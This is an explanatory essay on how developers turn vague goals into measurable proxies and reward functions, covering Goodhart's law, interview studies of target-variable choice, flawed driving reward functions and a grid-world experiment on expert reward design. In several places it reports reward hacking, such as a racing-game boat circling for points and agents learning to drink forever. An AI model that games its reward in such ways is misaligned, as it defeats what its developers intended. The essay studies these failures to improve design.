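# Choosing what an AI system should optimise when "best" rests on the developer's judgement

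## Goals, proxies and the places where judgement enters

Most machine learning systems learn by optimisation, in which a training process repeatedly adjusts the system to raise a number chosen by the developers, or to lower it if it counts errors. Developers often want something that nobody can measure directly, such as sound advice or a strong shortlist of job candidates, so they choose a measurable proxy. Much of that choice rests on their own sense of what "best" means, which they may never write down.

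The intended outcome is what the developer wants the system to bring about, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is a measurable signal the developer uses in its place. The objective is the quantity that training or selection increases, and developers usually build it from one or more proxies.

### From a goal to a score

A developer may begin with little more than a feeling for good and bad results. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018), a research agenda from a group mostly at DeepMind, says objectives are hard to design partly because the user "only has an implicit understanding of the task objective". To turn that understanding into an objective, the developer looks for signals that tend to accompany good results and writes a rule that combines them into one score. A training or search process then changes the system in whatever direction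 raises the score.

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) illustrate the steps from goal to behaviour with a robot that carries a mug. The designer wants the mug to arrive in time without anything breaking, which they call the ideal specification. The designer then writes a formula, the design specification, which might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The formula omits breakage and uses distance from other objects instead, presumably because the robot can measure distance at every moment, while measuring breakage directly would mean letting mugs break. What the robot then does is the revealed specification.

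### An invented example: the support assistant

Suppose a company wants its support assistant to give customers the "best" answers. It tests two replies to a common complaint, sending each to 1,000 users (the figures here are invented). Reply A, which is warm and confident, gets approval from 80% of users and solves the problem for 60%. Reply B, which asks users to work through a tedious check, gets approval from 65% and solves the problem for 75%.

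The help desk can log approval clicks, closed tickets and reopened tickets, but not whether the fault went away. Suppose the software closes a ticket as soon as the user clicks approval, or after a week of silence if they don't, and the company counts same-day closures. Suppose also that half of the users whose problem persists reopen their ticket and the other half give up.

| Per 1,000 users (invented figures) | Reply A | Reply B | Better reply on this count |
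|---|---|---|---|
| Approval clicks | 800 | 650 | A |
| Tickets closed the same day | 800 | 650 | A |
| Tickets reopened | 200 | 125 | B |
| Problems solved (not logged) | 600 | 750 | B |

A developer who goes by approval clicks will ship reply A, and one who goes by reopened tickets will ship reply B. Under this closing rule, closed tickets count the approval clicks a second time, so they aren't independent evidence that a problem is over. If a technician closed each ticket only after checking the fix, reply B would have more closed tickets.

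Choosing A here is a case of proxy failure, in which raising the proxy lowers the intended outcome: approvals rise by 15 percentage points and solved problems fall by 15. (The reasons why a signal comes apart from the outcome it used to track are a separate matter.)

### Where intuition comes in

Intuition here means a designer's judgement that does not come from a stated procedure or a measurement. It enters the support example at four points.

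Someone has to decide what counts as "best". In the table, the only goal is to solve the problem, but the company may also care about courtesy, speed, or not promising refunds it will not pay. It cannot determine from logs which of these should count. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, points out that the usual warnings about measurement assume the goal is understood and coherent, which it often isn't. His simplest case is a committee whose members want different things, where there may be no metric that correlates positively with all of their goals. A messier case is education, which might aim at job skills, curiosity, life satisfaction or informed citizens, and the people who set its priorities seldom discuss how these aims conflict.

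Each aspect then needs a signal. Manheim warns that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important, which is a reason not to default to whatever the log already contains. His example is the h-index, the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers have each been cited at least h times. Its inventor, the physicist J. E. Hirsch, recommended it partly because anyone could compute it from an existing citation database, and Manheim thinks the choice depended largely on what data were available.

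Predictive models raise the same difficulty through the target variable, the column of data that the model learns to predict. When the data does not include what the developer cares about, the target variable is a proxy. Amazon once developed a tool that gave job applicants' CVs between one and five stars. The company had no column for "excellent candidate", so it trained the tool on the CVs of people it had already hired, and the tool learned to favour applicants who resembled them. As Rudner and Toner recount, engineers discovered after several months that it marked down CVs containing words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". This kind of error is easy to miss beforehand because "people we hired" sounds so similar to "people worth hiring". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool.

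With more than one signal, somebody must also set the weights. Let the company score each reply as

score = *w* × (share who approve) + (1 − *w*) × (share who do not reopen their ticket)

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1. Reply A scores 0.80 on both parts, so its total is 0.80 whatever *w* is. Reply B scores 0.65*w* + 0.875(1 − *w*), which comes to 0.875 − 0.225*w*. B therefore wins only when *w* is below one third. A developer with no strong view might set both weights to one half as the neutral choice, and A would win by 0.80 to 0.7625. Had the company been able to log solved problems instead of reopened tickets, equal weights would have produced a tie at 0.70. The tipping point moves because reopened tickets catch only half of the failures, so B's real lead of 15 points shows up as 7.5. Manheim recommends combining several imperfect measures as a way to soften the faults of each,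 and that is sound advice, but the right weights depend on how much of the outcome each signal misses, which is exactly what the developer in this example does not know.

The developer makes the last judgement once the system is running, by looking at its behaviour and deciding whether it seems right. Leike and colleagues rely heavily on this step. They assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. They allow for exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it.

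Some failures are obvious. Rudner and Toner mention a boat in a racing game that learned to circle a harbour collecting points, repeatedly setting itself on fire, instead of finishing the race. They are more concerned about faults that stay hidden in testing and appear only over a long period or at large scale. Reply A would be such a fault. Since 800 users approved of it and only 600 had their problem solved, at least 200 approved of a reply that had not helped them. A developer reading the transcripts might miss this too, because they would see the same warm and confident text that those users saw.

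### The objective in training

Selection means choosing between two finished replies, while training changes the system itself. A policy is the rule, learned or fixed, by which a system chooses its actions or outputs. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving numbers in return. The reward function is the rule that supplies those numbers, and the system learns to maximise their total.

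Chess has a short reward function. Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), assign 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one and 0 to every other position. The queen needs no reward of its own because the player cares about it only so far as it helps to win. A support conversation has no final winning or losing position, and too many situations can arise in it for anyone to list them all and assign each a reward.

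Developers often get round this with a reward model: a model that learns from human or AI judgements to predict how a judge would rate an output, and whose predictions then serve as the reward. In a common version, people see two outputs and choose one. The model gives each output a score, *R*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*_A − *R*_B))

Equal scores mean that either reply is equally likely to be chosen. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones. If 80 out of 100 people prefer reply A in a side-by-side comparison, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39. That figure summarises what people chose, but it does not show whose fault went away unless the people choosing knew.

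A reward model is also a proxy, though a more flexible one than a formula. Van Roy judges that reward functions learned from human choices often do better than ones people write by hand, but are still prone to reward hacking. Reward hacking is a proxy failure in which a trained system scores well on its reward by behaving in ways the developer did not want.

How much this matters depends on optimisation pressure, which is how far a search or training process moves a system towards higher scores on the objective. Picking the better of two replies applies very little pressure. Generating a thousand replies and keeping the top scorer applies more, and weeks of training on millions of conversations can apply more still. Leike and colleagues thought that higher performance would make surprising unintended behaviour more likely, but granted that a more competent system might also be better at avoiding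 unsafe situations.

A bad result can come from a wrong objective or from a system that learns the right objective wrongly. If a developer rewards approval clicks, even a system that learns this objective perfectly will leave problems unsolved. Rewarding solved problems corrects the objective, but the system may still learn to recommend a restart for every fault because restarts fixed most of the faults it met in training. Leike and colleagues argue that a separate reward model helps developers examine the two failures separately, by checking first whether the reward model matches the user's intentions and then whether the policy does. Rudner and Toner add that even a well-specified objective can lead to harm, since the designer may be malicious or indifferent.

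### A short history of the warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned of this danger in 1960. In a passage that Van Roy quotes, he wrote that if people use a machine they cannot easily interrupt, they should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Most of the later and better-known versions of this warning are about people and institutions.

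The most famous example of a failed proxy came from central banking. The fullest account is by the British economist Charles Goodhart himself, which an anonymous blog reposted without naming its source, under the title *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to target measures of the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure that had until then had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust were among the other possible causes, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

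At a conference in Sydney, Goodhart remarked that any regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia dates the conference to July 1975 and the volume of papers, two of them by Goodhart, to 1976. The blog's account describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation, and in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart also calls it a throwaway line. The "law" began as a joke about a few countries' monetary statistics, and although it deserves attention as a warning, calling it a law adds no evidence for it.

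Manheim thinks Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, probably had the idea before Goodhart did. Campbell held that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. One of his examples was school tests, which measure achievement reasonably well until teachers start teaching to them. The usual reference is Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, but he had presented a version of that paper in Hungary in May 1974. In 1975 Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", which *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* treats as an influential early contribution to the business literature on incentives.

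The sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about audit in British universities. She was restating a line from Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996): "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her wording is broader than Goodhart's and omits his reference to statistical regularities.

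In Goodhart's, Campbell's and Strathern's cases, people respond to the measure. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* notes that this includes those who set the target as well as those who must meet it. In Goodhart's account, authorities like to show that they have hit their targets and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so. An AI developer whose headline metric is rising has a similar reason not to examine it too closely. Wiener's warning applies even when nobody is trying to look good, because a machine can still pursue the wrong purpose.

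### Why designers use proxies anyway

After sixty years of such warnings, developers still optimise proxies, mostly for good reasons such as cost. The support company could phone every user a week later to ask whether the fault had gone, but it would have to pay callers, whereas an approval click costs almost nothing.

Speed is another reason to use a proxy. Manheim lists immediacy among the qualities a useful metric needs, because late feedback is hard to act on and some outcomes arrive too late to measure at all. A school cannot wait thirty years to learn whether its pupils became informed citizens. Likewise, a training process that adjusts an assistant many times a day cannot rely on a measurement that takes a week.

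Often there is also nothing better available. Leike and colleagues observe that answering emails and running a business, unlike games, do not come with a score. A developer can sometimes avoid writing an objective by having the system imitate people, which works reasonably well for driving or household chores. But imitation is limited to what people can demonstrate, and developers often want a system to do things people cannot.

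Proxies have also worked, sometimes very well. Rudner and Toner argue that machine learning has advanced furthest on tasks where a good-enough proxy was easy to find. Making few errors on a fixed set of labelled pictures is a proxy for recognising any picture correctly. Predicting the next word of a text is a proxy, though far from a perfect one, for responding sensibly to any prompt. But researchers typically measured the accuracy of machine translation with an automatic score called BLEU, which Leike and colleagues considered a poor proxy that produces degenerate results when a system optimises it directly. Researchers probably used it anyway because a program can compute it in moments, while a bilingual reader takes longer and has to be paid.

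## What designers report: interviews, surveys and published reward functions

Developers use proxies because of cost, speed and a lack of alternatives, but these reasons don't explain how they choose between proxies. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists about that choice, eight in education and seven in healthcare. For the first 30 to 40 minutes of each interview, the participant described a past project, including any doubts about the target variable. They then worked on an invented case, such as predicting which students are "academically at-risk", and chose from a fixed list of outcomes. The interviewer then showed them charts of how well a model could predict each outcome and asked whether their choice still seemed right.

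"Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with whatever materials are at hand. Guerdan and colleagues use it because their participants usually started with columns of data recorded for another purpose, tried one as a target, looked at the result and then changed the target. The participants rarely designed a measure first and then collected data to fit it.

### Five criteria

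The participants weighed five things when they chose a target variable:

- validity, or how well the target captures the concept they care about
- predictability, or how accurately a model can predict the target
- simplicity, or how easily the team can explain and maintain the model
- portability, or how well the definition carries over to another region or institution
- resources, or what the target costs to collect and use

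These often conflict. The director of a data science team at a large education company thought an essay-scoring model with several targets would be more valid, but dropped it because the code was too fragile to run in schools across the country. A data scientist at an online maths tutoring platform wanted more test scores to check a model against, but would not have tested pupils more often even if schools had allowed it, because tests take time away from lessons. Another participant settled for coarse categories of animal disease so that a model would work across veterinary clinics.

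Participants were stricter about accuracy than about validity. One would continue with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a standard accuracy measure, the area under the ROC curve. (This is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) In several projects, participants relaxed their standards for validity to gain accuracy or simplicity. Guerdan and colleagues call this drift standard erosion. They think it happens because accuracy comes as a single number, while validity takes several kinds of evidence to assess. If they are right, the convenience that leads developers to use a proxy also affects how they compare proxies.

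### Five ways of changing the target

When a target fell short on one of these criteria, participants changed it in one of five ways. The simplest, which Guerdan and colleagues call piggybacking, was to reuse a formulation from earlier work. One participant, designing a model to inform university admissions, proposed predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0 because other teams had used that target.

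The essay-scoring director followed precedent and began with quadratic weighted kappa, the field's most prominent measure of agreement with human markers, which penalises large errors much more heavily than small ones. The model that did best on this measure predicted the middle scores well but almost never gave a six, the top mark, presumably because an uncertain model does better by avoiding the extremes. Some students wrote 30 to 60 attempts at an essay in pursuit of a perfect score, so the director switched to a measure that gave them some chance of getting one.

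Composing combines several outcomes into one target. A participant who wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of first-year college students compared their school grades with the grades expected from their standardised test scores. A student with an expected average of 3.4 and an actual average of 2.9 (invented figures) would have a gap of −0.5, which would count as a sign of poor work ethic. The participant later found that students with low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework, and that the predictions matched who stayed on and graduated. This is some evidence for the measure, but illness or a part-time job could produce the same gap and also make a student less likely to graduate.

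Combined targets can also be hard to defend to colleagues. Another participant built a model that inferred student "engagement" from several outcomes. When the model showed that a new feature had not improved engagement, the software engineers and product managers questioned the model. The participant went back to a single outcome they regarded as "hard data", but still believed the combined measure was more valid.

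Swapping means replacing the outcome altogether. A healthcare researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes started with a cardiovascular outcome, but it was hard to predict. The researcher switched to kidney function, which was so closely related to the biomarkers in the data that the model may have been predicting something already contained in its inputs. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

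Two participants used bridging, in which a team replaces a measure that is hard to collect with an easier one, and checks the two against each other wherever it has both. The tutoring platform had good reading-test data from only a small fraction of its schools. Its data scientist trained a model to predict test scores from how pupils behaved in an early lesson, confirmed that it did reasonably well, and used it to identify weak readers at the other schools. The team could then see whether rewritten lessons helped those pupils. The reliability of this method depends on whether the schools that shared test scores resembled the rest.

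Refining means keeping the outcome but adjusting its definition. One participant and a vet used rules to label which animals in a set of veterinary records had a given disease. They looked for mislabelled cases and added more rules to correct them, such as rules about white blood cell counts. They repeated this 20 to 30 times and stopped when about 10% of the labels were still wrong.

One participant found a flaw that none of these changes could fix. The model was meant to screen everyone who came to a general clinic for risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. But only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results. The participant stopped the project and later learned that biostatisticians had a method suited to this kind of data, the case-control study.

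### How participants judged validity

Participants made some checks using only their knowledge of the setting. When asked about using length of hospital stay to measure how sick a patient is, one participant objected that staffing and crowding also affect it. Another wanted to detect students who were "gaming" a lesson by using hints to get through questions without thinking. A student can try hard and still answer wrongly, so the participant combined accuracy with response time and use of hints. Participants also considered what the model was for. The effect of changing one lesson might show up in the next few questions, while judging a change to a whole course might need end-of-year results.

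Participants also checked individual cases and overall patterns. The essay-scoring director printed essays and asked former teachers on the staff to explain each score. Another participant compared how common a disease was in the diagnostic codes with its known prevalence. The tutoring data scientist plotted scores against the number of attempts and looked for a smoothly rising curve.

Most of these checks compare the proxy with what the designer or a colleague already expects, so they also depend on intuition. Measuring results in use is a stricter test of the proxy. One participant, whose model picked out "clinically relevant" parts of medical records, ran a field study to see whether the model saved clinicians time.

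Guerdan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and required experience in the field, and many of their examples come from highly experienced people. Fifteen interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is or whether it produces better systems. Interviews are also a weak way to study intuition, because people cannot easily report choices they didn't notice making, and the participants sometimes applied these strategies without a second thought. The invented case helps a little, since the interviewer could hear the reasoning as it happened.

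### One project, from business goal to credit score

Fieldwork relies less on memory, because a researcher can watch a team change its mind. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork, from June to November 2017, during which one of the two authors worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. Guerdan and colleagues give the length as eighteen months. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

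The paper describes a project at a subsidiary it calls CarCorp. CarCorp collected details of people with poor or limited credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. The project manager wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

The staff disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and narrowed this to a lead the dealer could finance. Since dealers had different approval rules, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve the loan.

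CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017 but had little data on which ones dealers approved, because few dealers shared their decisions. The team turned to credit scores, which strongly affect approval. The law kept CarCorp from getting exact scores without a person's consent, but it had a range, such as 476 to 525, for about a tenth of its leads. The team hoped to predict the ranges for the rest.

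The ranges came from different sources and overlapped. Business analysts then simplified the task to predicting which leads had scores above 500, because market analysis and word of mouth suggested that such scores greatly improved the chance of approval. Many leads fell in the range 476 to 525, which spanned the cutoff, and there the models did little better than chance. Free data from the tax authority did not help. The team considered buying credit data but could not tell whether it would be useful without buying it. The project stopped two months later.

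Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. A credit score above 500 stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for whether a lead was financeable, which stood in for quality. Each substitution was reasonable given the data, but together they changed who would benefit. The matching version could still have sent a person with a score of 480 to a dealer who had approved similar people, whereas with the cut-off CarCorp might never have passed that person on to any dealer. But the matching version would also have repeated whatever biases the dealers already had. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer, and report that the team never explicitly discussed the ethics of the choice.

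The last proxy also changed how people saw the problem. A business analyst explained the failure by saying that it was hard to tell one kind of bad credit from another. His explanation left out the original concern, which was whether dealers would have stayed with CarCorp.

This is one project. Passi and Barocas chose it because the work of defining the problem was especially visible in it, though they say they saw similar dynamics in others. No model went into use, so the case can't show whether the final proxy would have harmed anyone or lost CarCorp any dealers.

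### Whether to define the concept first

Some measurement theorists would say that CarCorp's team worked in the wrong order. Traditionally, an analyst names the concept, designs a way to measure it and only then collects data, a procedure for which Guerdan and colleagues cite Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). For example, a psychologist who wants to measure mathematical ability writes a test before seeing any scores.

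A good reason to work in this order is that data cannot reveal every fault in a proxy. Passi and Barocas give the example of a model that learns from arrest records because nobody has a record of all crimes. If the police arrest some groups more readily than others, the test records will have the same bias as the training records, and the model will look accurate. To notice the problem, someone needs an idea of crime that does not come from the arrest records. The accuracy figures in the coeliac project did not reveal its flaw either.

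Guerdan and colleagues agree that bad measurement causes many failures in AI systems, but doubt that the traditional order, in which a team settles its target before training, can fix them. Most teams cannot collect the data they would like; as the coeliac participant said, "you can't create data that don't exist". Some faults, such as the missing sixes in essay scoring, appear only after a model has run. Guerdan and colleagues therefore think that forcing a team to follow the traditional order would take away the process by which it finds workable solutions. They count the tutoring platform's reading measure among the successes of improvisation.

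But the tutoring data scientist also said that, with unlimited access to data, the team would have collected test scores from everyone. The case suggests that improvisation is a good response to scarce data, not that it beats planning when a team can collect the data it needs. The evidence that improvisation works is also limited, because it comes largely from participants' own assessments of their projects.

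The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Guerdan's participants had a concept in mind before they touched the data, and nobody argues that a team should ignore what the data reveal. They differ over how firmly to fix the concept beforehand. Guerdan and colleagues propose that a team set a minimum standard for each of the five criteria before it starts and leave the target open. This might limit standard erosion, although a minimum for validity would be the hardest to write down. They suggest the idea for future work and did not test it.

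Developers of generative AI face a similar choice when they decide how to score outputs. To measure "helpfulness", for instance, they have to turn it into instructions for the people who rate a model's answers. Guerdan and colleagues cite recent studies in which practitioners had to revise several times before the ratings matched what they meant. The participants in their own study built predictive models, so the researchers leave open whether the same five criteria apply to scoring generative AI.

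### Published reward functions for self-driving cars

Outsiders can inspect a published reward function without relying on its designer's memory. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the reward functions in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving systems, mostly in simulators, and studies ten of the papers in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its learning problem, which includes the reward function, the discount on later rewards, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the other nine papers' authors.

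They propose eight sanity checks, most of which a designer can apply before training anything:

| Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Extra rewards for behaving in a recommended way, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
| Mismatched preferences | A drive that people agree is worse earns a higher total than a better one |
| Undesired risk tolerance | Driving earns more than staying parked at a crash rate that people would not accept |
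| Learnable loopholes | The trained system repeats unwanted behaviour that the reward encourages |
| Missing attributes | An outcome matters to people but does not affect the reward |
| Redundant attributes | Two parts of the reward count the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward to make a particular system perform better |
| Incomplete description | The designer has not written down the whole learning problem |

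A reward function that fails any of the checks from shaping to loopholes has a fault. Failing any of the other checks is a warning.

Reward shaping was common, appearing in 13 of the 19 papers. Designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane or keeping their distance from other vehicles, and penalised them for changing lanes. These incentives usually encourage good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One paper on a racing game reports that the car missed the best trajectories partly because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track, which the reward encouraged.

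To check for mismatched preferences, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how a reward function can get this wrong. If a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing, the car that crashes gets 3 and the parked car gets 0.

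In seven of the nine focus papers that allowed the comparison, the reward function scored a car that crashed halfway above one that stayed parked. One of the seven introduced the CARLA driving simulator. Its reward was 1 for each metre of progress, while total collision damage had a weight of only −0.00002. Knox and colleagues estimate that on a one-kilometre route, a car that crashed halfway would score about 501 and a parked car 0.

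The other two reward functions score parking higher than a crash that is certain to happen. But a real driver faces only a chance of crashing, so the next step is to work out how large that chance can be before parking scores better than driving. One of the two functions, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections, is simple enough to work through. It gives −0.01 for every 0.2-second time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side.

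Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that a car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds, or 100 steps. The totals are then:

- successful crossing: 1 − (20 × 0.01) = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − (10 × 0.01) = −10.1
- no movement: −(100 × 0.01) = −1

Let *p* be the share of attempts that succeed. Driving and staying put earn the same on average when

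−1 = 0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. At that point the car makes about five successful crossings for every crash. Adding the half crossing that ends in the crash gives 5.56 crossings per collision, and at roughly 20 metres each this comes to about 0.11 km. A car that crashes slightly less often than once every 110 metres would therefore score better by driving than by staying put.

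The other reward function, from a paper on driving through crowds, was the most cautious of the nine, with a threshold of about 1 km per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car at this threshold would still crash 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US, which implies that those drivers go about 2,000 km between collisions. Raising the intersection reward's threshold even to that level, with everything else unchanged, would require increasing the collision penalty from 10 to roughly 180,000.

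These figures are rough. They depend on assumed speeds and distances, leave out the discounting of later rewards that nearly all the papers used, and compare a simulated turn at one intersection with police-reported crashes on every kind of road. These limitations are unlikely to explain a gap of three or four orders of magnitude.

A more serious objection is that a large crash penalty may teach the learner never to move, so a designer might deliberately keep the penalty low. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer could start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. They think the reward should reflect what people want from the finished driver, and any help for the learner should be separate and temporary.

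Isele and colleagues probably didn't think one crash in six attempts was acceptable. Their reward function implies that trade-off whether or not they calculated it, and it may not reflect what they value.

### Trial and error

How these teams designed their rewards helps explain such accidents. Eight of the teams behind the focus papers described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward as a weighted sum, trained a system on it, and changed the weights or the terms until the system behaved well enough.

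The practice seems common outside driving too. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 22 of them (92%) had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. If they had been a random sample of all practitioners, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 99%. The survey is also not fully independent of the driving study, since Knox, Allievi and Peter Stone worked on both. Still, if trial and error were rare, only a very unusual sample would produce these answers.

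A practitioner who reports using trial and error may have worked carefully or carelessly. Knox and colleagues approve of changing the reward if the designer does so only to reflect what watching the system has taught them about good performance. They also approve of tuning extra rewards that the designer keeps separate from the true ones. They object to redefining the task to make one learning method look better, because the reward may then suit only that method and the conditions of the test.

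The driving researchers and the data scientists therefore worked in much the same way. Changing a weight because the car's behaviour showed that the designer had forgotten the passenger is like revising the essay measure because no student could get a six. Changing the weight because the car then learns faster is closer to choosing kidney function because it is easier to predict. A designer may do both in one afternoon and remember only the better reason, so self-reports are poor evidence of which is more common. They also cannot show whether a tuned reward is worse than the one the designer would otherwise have written, which is partly why Booth and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 30 experts.

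## Controlled studies of people choosing an objective

Booth and colleagues gave experts a toy problem with a known answer so that they could judge the reward functions the experts wrote. In the problem, a simulated agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has 200 time steps, and at each step it can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only where the food is, and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is for the agent to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, so drinking matters only because it lets the agent eat.

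### Four numbers

The designer writes the reward function as four numbers, [*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*], one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | *a* | *b* |
| Not hungry | *c* | *d* |

The goal itself translates into [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives one point for every step without hunger and ignores thirst.

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were research master's students and one was a postdoc. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and to train at least three agents while thinking aloud. They earned $40, plus $10 if their choices produced one of the ten best agents when the researchers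 repeated the training. The first twelve participants struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four one.

Each training run put the food and water in randomly chosen corners, and a participant's reward was supposed to work in all twelve possible layouts. To check this, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and measured how much of the time it kept the agent fed. They counted the reward as valid if this policy did as well as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. Because they computed the policies directly, a failure on this test comes from the reward, not from poor learning.

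Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were in opposite corners. With only 30 people, the true share for opposite corners among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 66%. Even 66% is low for experts working on a problem with two yes-or-no variables.

### How a sensible ranking rewards endless drinking

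One participant, P25, submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] and explained the numbers aloud. P25 considered being neither hungry nor thirsty the best state and gave it 1, and considered being both the worst and gave it −1. P25 thought it was better to be hungry but not thirsty than thirsty but not hungry, so those states got 0.3 and −0.35 respectively.

As a ranking of how well off the agent is at a given moment, this is mostly sensible. But a learning algorithm maximises the total. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid. Once the agent reaches the food, it can eat for about ten steps on average before it becomes thirsty. A round trip then earns roughly:

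- nine steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- ten steps of eating: 10 × 1.0 = 10
- nine steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty: 9 × −1.0 = −9

This comes to 3.7 points in 28 steps. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 points in the same time. The real gap is wider, because on about six trips in ten the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food. The best policy under P25's reward is therefore to stay at the water and drink forever, which scores nothing on the actual goal.

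Another participant, P23, saw this danger during the session and said that rewarding the hungry-but-not-thirsty state was "not the way to go", since the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. But the reward P23 submitted, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], gives that state half a point. When the food is three steps away, a round trip earns about 11.35 points and drinking for the same 16 steps earns 8, so the agent should eat. When the food is nine steps away, the two earn almost the same, 14.05 and 14, and drinking becomes the better choice because thirst cuts some trips short. Booth and colleagues found that P23's reward was valid for adjacent corners and invalid for opposite ones.

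Participants could easily have missed a fault like the one in P23's reward, which appears only when food and water are in opposite corners, as they are in four of the twelve layouts. If every layout was equally likely, someone who trained an agent once on such a reward had a two-in-three chance of getting a layout where the reward was sound.

### What the experts were thinking

Booth and colleagues sorted what participants said during the sessions into themes and identified six strategies: folklore, intuition, trial and error, testing a hypothesis, choosing at random, and reasoning. P25 relied on folklore, saying "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important". P27 reasoned about the same setting and concluded that the scaling factor should be large because the agent might rarely find food. P28 ranked the best and worst states with some care, then gave one of the others "some arbitrary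 small value". Participants often switched between strategies, so the experiment cannot show which works best.

Half the participants justified at least one change to their reward by pointing to something they thought was wrong with it, which is the kind of revision Knox and colleagues approve of. But 83% set numbers by ranking how good each state was, as P25 did, and only 30% mentioned that reward adds up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. They also cite Knox and Stone's earlier finding that non-experts who train an agent through feedback tend to judge each moment this way.

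All these participants had studied a field whose algorithms maximise total reward, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. It seems more likely that people naturally rate how good a state is when they have to put a number on it.

### Shaping and overfitting

All but one of the participants (97%) shaped their rewards, adding incentives beyond the goal, although every available algorithm could learn from the unshaped reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. Shaping had some justification, because the bonus depended on the agent's cumulative score, which fast learning could raise, and earlier research on a version of this grid world had found that a shaped reward did best.

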